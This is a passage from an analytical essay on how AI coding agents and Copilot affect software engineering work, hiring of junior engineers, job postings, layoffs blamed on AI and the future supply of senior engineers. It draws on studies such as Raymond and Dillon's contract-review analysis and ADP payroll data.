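Better models would affect some of this work more than the rest. Harnesses will probably need maintenance as long as models keep changing, because every update can break something that used to work, but an agent could do much of that maintenance. In experiments, programs already revise harnesses automatically, and one of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees was building an agent whose harness improves itself.

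Whether people keep reviewing code depends on how far they can trust agents to maintain it. Lyu and colleagues found that 54% of builders of agents thought it effective to let agents diagnose and repair code that nobody on the team understands, the lowest share for any practice in the survey. Support could grow quickly if agents made fewer mistakes. But people's reviewing skills could also decline faster than agents improve. Firms would then still have a person approve every change, but reviewers would catch very few mistakes.

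As code takes less effort to write, deciding what to build becomes a bigger job, at least for now. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, and somebody had to decide that each of those projects was worth doing. But they also described the line between what they delegate and what they keep as a "moving target", and design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of their Claude Code use in six months. Agents may take over more of these decisions where a firm can measure the result, such as which version of a page sells more subscriptions. It is harder to see how they would settle a dispute between two managers who want different things.

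Legal responsibility is the part of engineers' work least likely to move to agents, though it may not take up much of their time. Shen and Tamkin point out that when factories and accounting offices automated their work, people remained liable for the errors. That gives firms a reason to make sure the person who answers for a change is the one who asked for it. Some of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees also want this, because an engineer who has to answer for 10,000 lines of code may decide to submit fewer.

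## Employment, hiring and junior engineers

If engineers keep only the work of deciding what software to build, checking it and taking responsibility for it, firms may need fewer engineers. But cheaper software can lead customers to order much more of it, so firms may instead need more engineers. The outcome depends largely on how strongly demand responds to price.

### How cheaper software could create or destroy jobs

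Suppose each engineer produces *A* times as much finished software as before, and competition lowers its price in step, to 1/*A* of the old price. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly customers respond. If it is constant, they buy *A*^*e* times as much. Each engineer now makes *A* times as much, so the number of engineers changes by a factor of

A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

In the 100-hour example, agents raised output by 25% even though reviews took a fifth longer. The price of software would then fall by 20%. If the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, customers would buy 12% more software and firms would need 11% fewer engineers. If it were 1.5, customers would buy 40% more and firms would need 12% more engineers.

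| Elasticity of demand | Engineers needed if output per engineer rises 25% | Engineers needed if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% fewer | 29% fewer |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 12% more | 41% more |

A bigger productivity gain makes the effect larger but doesn't reverse it. That depends only on whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

The formula assumes that sellers pass the whole saving on to customers. If they cut prices by 11% instead of 20%, firms need 5% fewer engineers even with an elasticity of 1.5. It also assumes that pay stays the same, that all engineers are alike, and that demand doesn't change for other reasons. If agents could make software without people, extra demand would create no work for engineers.

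Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity of demand for software made with agents. Bessen (2026) argues from past growth in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* that it is high. The United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, but total software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year.

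These figures are compatible with an elasticity above or below 1. Output per developer rose 150% between 2003 and 2025, or about 4.3% a year. If prices fell at that rate and caused all the growth in output, the elasticity would be ln(1.093)/ln(1.043), or about 2.1. But people also bought more software because they got smartphones and faster internet. If purchases would have grown 5% a year even at constant prices, the elasticity would be just under 1.

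Demand can also stop responding to lower prices. In Bessen's example, cloth became so cheap in the 19th century that textile employment grew for decades even as machines took over most of the labor. By the middle of the 20th century, people had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Software may be nearing that point in some markets, since Demirer and colleagues found that a rise in new apps brought no rise in total use. Demand for companies' internal systems seems much further from that point, since most firms have a long list of things they would like to fix.

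In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) expect demand to respond more in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products. Employment could therefore fall first and recover later.

### What happened to hiring when firms adopted Copilot

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides the best evidence on how an AI coding tool affects jobs. It tracks 5,414 multinational firms from January 2021 to June 2025, which together employ 38% of US programmers. The dates when each firm bought Copilot come from GitHub's records, and the numbers of hires and departures come from Revelio Labs, which compiles public professional profiles.

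A simple comparison of firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't can be used to argue either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, depending on the measure. Buyers had hired unusually fast in the 2021 boom. After ChatGPT's release, their technical hiring fell 10% relative to the other firms, but their technical workforce stayed about 7% larger than before.

Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using the dates of contract reviews. All the firms already stored their code on GitHub and met its sales staff on a regular schedule set before Copilot's business version went on sale in January 2023. Buying a new tool at a large company requires lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers, and a review brings them together anyway. So a firm with a review in March 2023 was likely to adopt Copilot sooner than a similar firm with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to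 its hiring plans.

A year after their review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall came from the extra adopters. Dividing the hiring effect by the adoption effect (−0.079/0.193 = −0.41 on a logarithmic scale) gives a fall of about 34% in those firms' hiring. Raymond and Dillon's main estimate, from quarterly data, is 29%.

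The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the quarterly estimate runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The 7.6% fall after a review is easier to distinguish from chance, though only just.

The differences between kinds of workers are more informative:

| Workers | Estimated change in quarterly hiring after adoption |
|---|---|
| Junior software engineers | 40% fewer |
| Experienced software engineers | 15% fewer, but consistent with no change |
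| Systems and infrastructure engineers | 24% more, but consistent with no change |

Across eight technical occupations, junior hiring fell more where writing code was a larger part of the job, a pattern that is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of junior technical hires going into the most code-heavy occupations fell from 72% to an estimated 52%. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern, but firms became more selective. Newly hired experienced software engineers were about 1.3 years further past their first degree than before, and the share with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points.

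Two checks make Copilot a more plausible cause of the drop in hiring than a general hiring freeze. Hiring didn't fall after earlier contract reviews, though it should have if reviews simply coincided with budget cuts. Firms also didn't hire fewer accountants after a review.

The study covers a period when Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions. Versions of Claude Code and Cursor designed for businesses came out only after the data end. The average firm in the sample had more than 8,000 employees, so some of the juniors these firms didn't hire may have found work at smaller companies. Junior hiring may have fallen because Copilot saved work or because managers expected it to, and the study's design can't separate the two. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though a fall in junior hiring doesn't obviously make Copilot look good.

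Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. This is compatible with the 7.6% fall in hiring, because a fall of that size changes the size of a workforce slowly. Raymond and Dillon also detected no change in total technical staff after a year.

### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers covers many occupations besides software. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million US employees from the payroll company ADP. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than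 if it had grown as fast as in the rest (1 − 89/110). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap is widening, but more slowly than the published headline figures suggest. Versions of the paper with data to July and September 2025 reported 13% and 16%, using a model that adjusted for shocks to each firm. The 19% comes from a simpler measure, by which the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025.

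Firms created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people ask Claude to do a task for them, with no such pattern in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Their estimate for the most exposed occupations falls from 18 percentage points to 9 when they control for the share of workers with a college degree. The lower estimate is better if the pandemic damaged the education of people who went to college in those years. The higher one is better if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, because the adjustment then removes part of AI's own effect.

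The government's American Community Survey also shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 2.2 points behind their employment in the least exposed, and the true difference could be zero. The ADP records show a gap of 13.2 points for the same period. ADP's sample has too many large firms and includes only firms that existed throughout the period, so it may miss young people who went to work for new or small employers.

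Critics also point out that the exposed occupations were losing ground before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that part of that earlier decline was the end of a pandemic boom. By November 2022 those occupations were back at their 2018–2019 position relative to other occupations, and they have since fallen about 17 points below it. This is good evidence that the decline is more than a return to normal, but it doesn't establish what caused the further fall.

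Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% "from 2024". That starting date is doubtful, because the Index may be describing the same fall as a chart by SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy, which measures ADP's figures for developers from November 2022. A 20% drop since 2024 would be much steeper than one since 2022, so the date needs checking before anyone uses the figure to measure how fast agents are replacing juniors.

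### Job counts and vacancies

Employment in coding jobs is still growing, according to official figures, but more slowly than before. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, used a monthly government survey to track employment in jobs that require a lot of programming. To account for industries growing and shrinking, they calculated how many coders there would be if coders had kept a constant share of each industry's workforce. After this adjustment, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before it. Over three years, that would leave about 9% fewer coders than the earlier trend implied.

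Some of the missing coders may be self-employed, a group that Narayanan and Kapoor say this method can't capture. The comparison also can't show whether the slowdown came from AI or from something else that affects coders in every industry.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of US developers, quality assurance analysts and testers to grow 10% between 2025 and 2035. The bureau calls this much faster than average, but it is just under 1% a year. According to Bessen's figures, the number of developers alone grew by roughly a fifth in about three years after ChatGPT's release.

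Vacancies fell further than employment and have partly recovered. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a daily index, was at 72 on 1 May 2026, down from 100 in February 2020. The recovery has helped experienced people much more than beginners. In the first quarter of 2026, employers wanted a senior person in 69.3% of software postings and a beginner in only 4.5%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research group.

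An analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab found that software job postings had risen almost 15% since Claude Code's launch in February 2025, while job postings overall fell 7%. Senior jobs accounted for 71% of the rise in software postings in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37% (some jobs are in both groups). This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are making engineers unnecessary, but the timing alone doesn't show that agents caused the rebound.

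Beginners' share of tech postings, already small, fell by only about one percentage point between 2019 and 2025, while the share for people with a few years' experience fell by 7.7 points. So the shift toward senior staff came mostly at the expense of mid-level jobs, at least among those advertised.

More recent data suggest that the rebound has stalled. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that engineering openings at more than 9,000 technology companies grew only 2.5% in the past year, after 15% in 2025 and 29% in 2024, and are fewer now than in March. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000.

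Worldwide openings have risen 44% since January 2024, while American hiring has fallen 17%. Rachitsky takes this to mean that good engineers are getting harder to find, but the figures may differ because they cover different places. Hiring is the better measure of demand, because posting a job takes little effort, especially now that AI can write the advertisement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which generative AI led employers to post more jobs that they had less intention of filling.

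### Separating AI from other causes

Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before businesses could buy Copilot. The Federal Reserve also began raising interest rates that March, which made it more expensive for companies to fund software that would earn money only years later. Firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and an Indeed economist quoted by CIO Dive blames part of the later slump on this.

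These causes matter, because hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot during Raymond and Dillon's study. Monthly hiring at these firms dropped by a third between January 2022 and December 2024, from 2.7% of the workforce to 1.8%.

At the same time, a US tax change meant that from 2022 companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. A startup that earns $1 million and spends all of it on developers has made no profit, but if it can deduct only a tenth of their pay in the first year, it owes tax on $900,000. This gave companies, especially those short of cash, a strong reason to hire fewer developers.

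Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue against each of these explanations by showing that the gap they found remains when they exclude computer occupations or technology firms, and when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. This argument works for young workers in general but is much weaker for software, because an analysis that leaves out programmers can't show whether taxes or overstaffing reduced the hiring of programmers. Their measure of sensitivity to interest rates also comes from before 2020 and depends mostly on industries that make goods.

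Raymond and Dillon deal with these causes more convincingly for software. They compare firms with earlier and later reviews on the same date, so both groups face the same interest rates and tax rules. Their results also barely change when they allow trends to differ by firm size and industry.

Offshoring could be another explanation, if AI makes it easier to give work to cheaper engineers abroad. The study found no shift in hiring toward India after a review among the 4,509 firms with staff there. The estimated fall in hiring was somewhat larger in India than at home, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate shift in either direction.

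Remote work is harder to dismiss as a cause of young graduates' troubles. A manager may be less willing to train a beginner over video calls, and the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can help with. Researchers at the New York Fed link those troubles more closely to remote work than to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that occupations exposed to AI did worse even among jobs people can't do remotely, but those jobs include bank tellers and receptionists, not programmers.

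Raymond and Dillon also estimated how much of the slump Copilot could explain. Average technical hiring per firm fell 29% between 2022 and 2024, from 55 people a quarter to 39. The answer depends on which firms the estimates apply to:

| Assumption | Share of the fall due to Copilot |
|---|---|
| Every firm reacted like the average firm after a review | 10% |
| Only firms that adopted because of a review hired less | 19% |
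| Every adopter cut hiring as much as those firms did | 51% |

Under all of these assumptions, at least about half of the slump had other causes. But Copilot had reached only about half of these firms by 2024, and agents can do much more than Copilot could then.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies increasingly cite AI when they cut staff. Narayanan and Kapoor examined several such announcements for their essay in AI as Normal Technology and found an explanation other than AI each time.

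- Block, which makes Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure, and a data scientist there reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.
- Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April, and its chief executive gave AI as the main reason. An activist investor had just demanded cost cuts. About 150 of the jobs were in the augmented reality division, which is not where the cuts would fall if agents were replacing programmers across the company.
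- Intuit announced 3,000 cuts in May, together with deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Reporters connected the two, but the chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI."

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "AI washing" for companies attributing layoffs to AI because becoming more efficient looks better than having hired too many people. In a survey they cite, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than citing financial trouble. Still, financial pressure and AI can both play a part. A company that needs to save money may cut more engineers because it believes agents can do some of their work.

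Counts of layoffs due to AI vary widely by source. Francis (2026) reports in *AI Job Displacement Statistics 2026* that employers cited AI for 87,714 US job cuts announced through May, or 22% of the total. New York State asks companies to tick a box on their mass layoff notices if AI is a cause. None of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first year ticked it. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, or 0.2%.

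The true share for New York is probably between those figures, because employers have a reason to mention AI to investors but leave it off a government form that journalists read. The form also covers all occupations in only one state, so it can't show what happened to engineers.

Another survey suggests that many cuts are based on forecasts. Among more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% said they had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they had already put to use. If the expected savings don't appear, the firms that cut staff in anticipation will have to hire again.

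Forecasts of workforce cuts from AI have been too high so far. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two McKinsey surveys. About a year ago, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within 12 months. This year, 14% say it did.

The scarcity of layoffs actually caused by AI is weak evidence that AI hasn't affected jobs, because a firm can shrink without dismissing anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept this, and say that AI affects jobs through slower hiring. A firm can cancel a vacancy at almost no cost, whereas firing engineers means paying severance, hurting morale and losing knowledge that agents need.

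The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's study had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6% fall in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of the technical staff. Those missing hires would not appear in any layoff notice or news report. According to *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first* (Collie, 2026), Meta laid off 8,000 people this spring and canceled 6,000 open positions, but only the 8,000 appear in counts of layoffs.

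### Who trains the next senior engineers

A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now, but if every firm does the same, there will eventually be too few senior engineers. The problem arises because engineers can take their training to another employer.

Suppose a junior costs $80,000 more over two years than their work is worth, counting the time of the colleagues who help them. After that, they are worth $120,000 more than their pay to whoever employs them. Training them creates $40,000 of value overall. But if half of all trainees leave after two years, the firm that trained them can expect to lose money:

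0.5 × 120,000 − 80,000 = −$20,000

If training a junior costs a firm $80,000 and returns $60,000, the firm does better to hire engineers whom someone else has trained. Agents make this problem worse by doing the simple work that used to cover part of a junior's cost. If small bug fixes once reduced that cost to $50,000, the same firm would have gained $10,000 from each trainee.

When firms hire fewer junior engineers, the resulting shortage of senior engineers appears years later. Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior engineers, of whom 50 leave each year. It hires 100 juniors a year, and half of them become seniors after five years, so the number of seniors stays constant. If firms hire 40% fewer juniors, the number of seniors doesn't change for five years. After that, only 30 new seniors arrive each year to replace the 50 who leave. Even if firms return to hiring 100 juniors as soon as the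 shortage appears, it keeps growing for another five years.

Market forces can partly correct this. When senior engineers become scarce, their pay rises, which gives firms a reason to train their own. Raymond and Dillon think firms may return to hiring juniors if the supply of seniors runs short. Juniors might also accept lower pay in return for training, and large companies that keep most of their staff can still profit from training them. But all of these responses are slow, because juniors need years of experience to become senior engineers.

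Students are already turning away from computer science. Enrollment in the major at four-year US universities fell 11% between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) describes graduates learning to work with AI to improve their chances of getting a job. The experiments in which people learned less when AI did more of the work suggest that this could leave gaps in their skills, depending on how they use it.

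Whether the shortage will matter depends on how good agents become. Allan worries about who will lead engineering teams once the current leaders retire. If agents can do most senior work by 2031, firms will need fewer leaders, and cutting junior hiring now will have done them little harm. If agents still need expert supervision, the firms that kept training people will have an advantage. A firm deciding today doesn't know which will happen, and it would pay the whole cost of training while its competitors shared the benefit.

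According to Francis, large technology companies hire about 65% fewer new graduates than they did in 2019, and early-stage startups hire about 76% fewer. These figures come secondhand from a company that sells software development, and a comparison with 2019 includes the effects of interest rates and the pandemic as well as AI.

Some smaller employers are hiring more developers. Rob Collie's data consultancy hired its first developer this year because AI made it worthwhile for a small company to build its own software. In a UK survey by the charity CodeYourFuture, 48% of firms planned to increase their software hiring (The Global Recruiter, *Tech "Job-pocalypse" Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture*, 2026). CodeYourFuture trains people for technology jobs, so it has an interest in that result. Neither example shows that the new jobs will go to beginners. If beginners do get them, small firms could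 provide some of the training that large ones no longer do.

Juniors who miss out can suffer even if the slump passes. Starting a career in a weak job market can reduce a person's pay for up to a decade, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

### Pay by seniority

If firms want fewer juniors and more seniors, seniors' pay should rise relative to juniors'. *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey, 2026) argues that the market is splitting this way and that the remaining engineers are very highly paid.

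The payroll records show no such split in base salaries. Among software developers, pay grew somewhat faster for those aged 22 to 25 than for older colleagues after ChatGPT's release, though the difference has since shrunk. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut back mainly on lower-paid juniors, which would raise the average pay of the remaining juniors even if none of them got a raise.

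Base salary is a poor measure of whether top engineers' pay is rising faster than other engineers' pay, because it leaves out the bonuses and company shares that many of the best engineers at technology firms receive. The median US developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but a median doesn't show how pay at the top is changing. Data on total pay by years of experience would be much more useful, especially data on people who stayed in the same job.

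### Figures that would distinguish displacement from a slump

Interest rates and overstaffing should affect hiring less as time passes. If they caused most of the fall in junior hiring, it should recover along with the rest of the market. If AI is replacing junior engineers, hiring could recover for experienced engineers while junior hiring falls further behind.

| Figure | Latest value | After a passing slump | If AI is displacing juniors |
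|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations | 19% in June 2026 | Narrows as hiring recovers | Stays or widens |
| Entry-level share of software postings | 4.5% in early 2026 | Holds steady or rises | Falls while total postings grow |
| US software engineers hired in a year | 113,000 to April 2026 | Rises for juniors and seniors | Rises only for seniors, or not at all |
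| Slowdown in coder employment, allowing for industry | 3 points a year | Disappears | Continues |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the payroll figures regularly, so the first of these will be easy to follow. A study of developers alone that compared young and experienced ones at the same firms would be more useful for this question. It would also need records from small and new companies, because juniors may be moving there from the large firms that dominate the current data.

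Even a lasting gap wouldn't prove that AI caused it, since remote work could also have a permanent effect. A stronger test would repeat Raymond and Dillon's study with agents. Claude Code's business version came out in August 2025 and Cursor's in October, so by the end of 2026 many large firms will have had a contract review when an agent was available. A year of hiring data after those reviews would be available in late 2027. If experienced hiring then fell along with junior hiring, agents would be replacing more than entry-level coding. If neither fell, the earlier drop may have reflected managers' expectations of AI more than its abilities.

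Researchers should also follow the price and output of software, because the long-run number of jobs depends on the elasticity of demand. Suppose nothing else affected demand and prices fell 20%. If customers bought only 10% more, the elasticity would be about 0.4, and further productivity gains would probably reduce employment. If they bought 40% more, it would be about 1.5, and firms would need more engineers in total, though they might still hire very few beginners.
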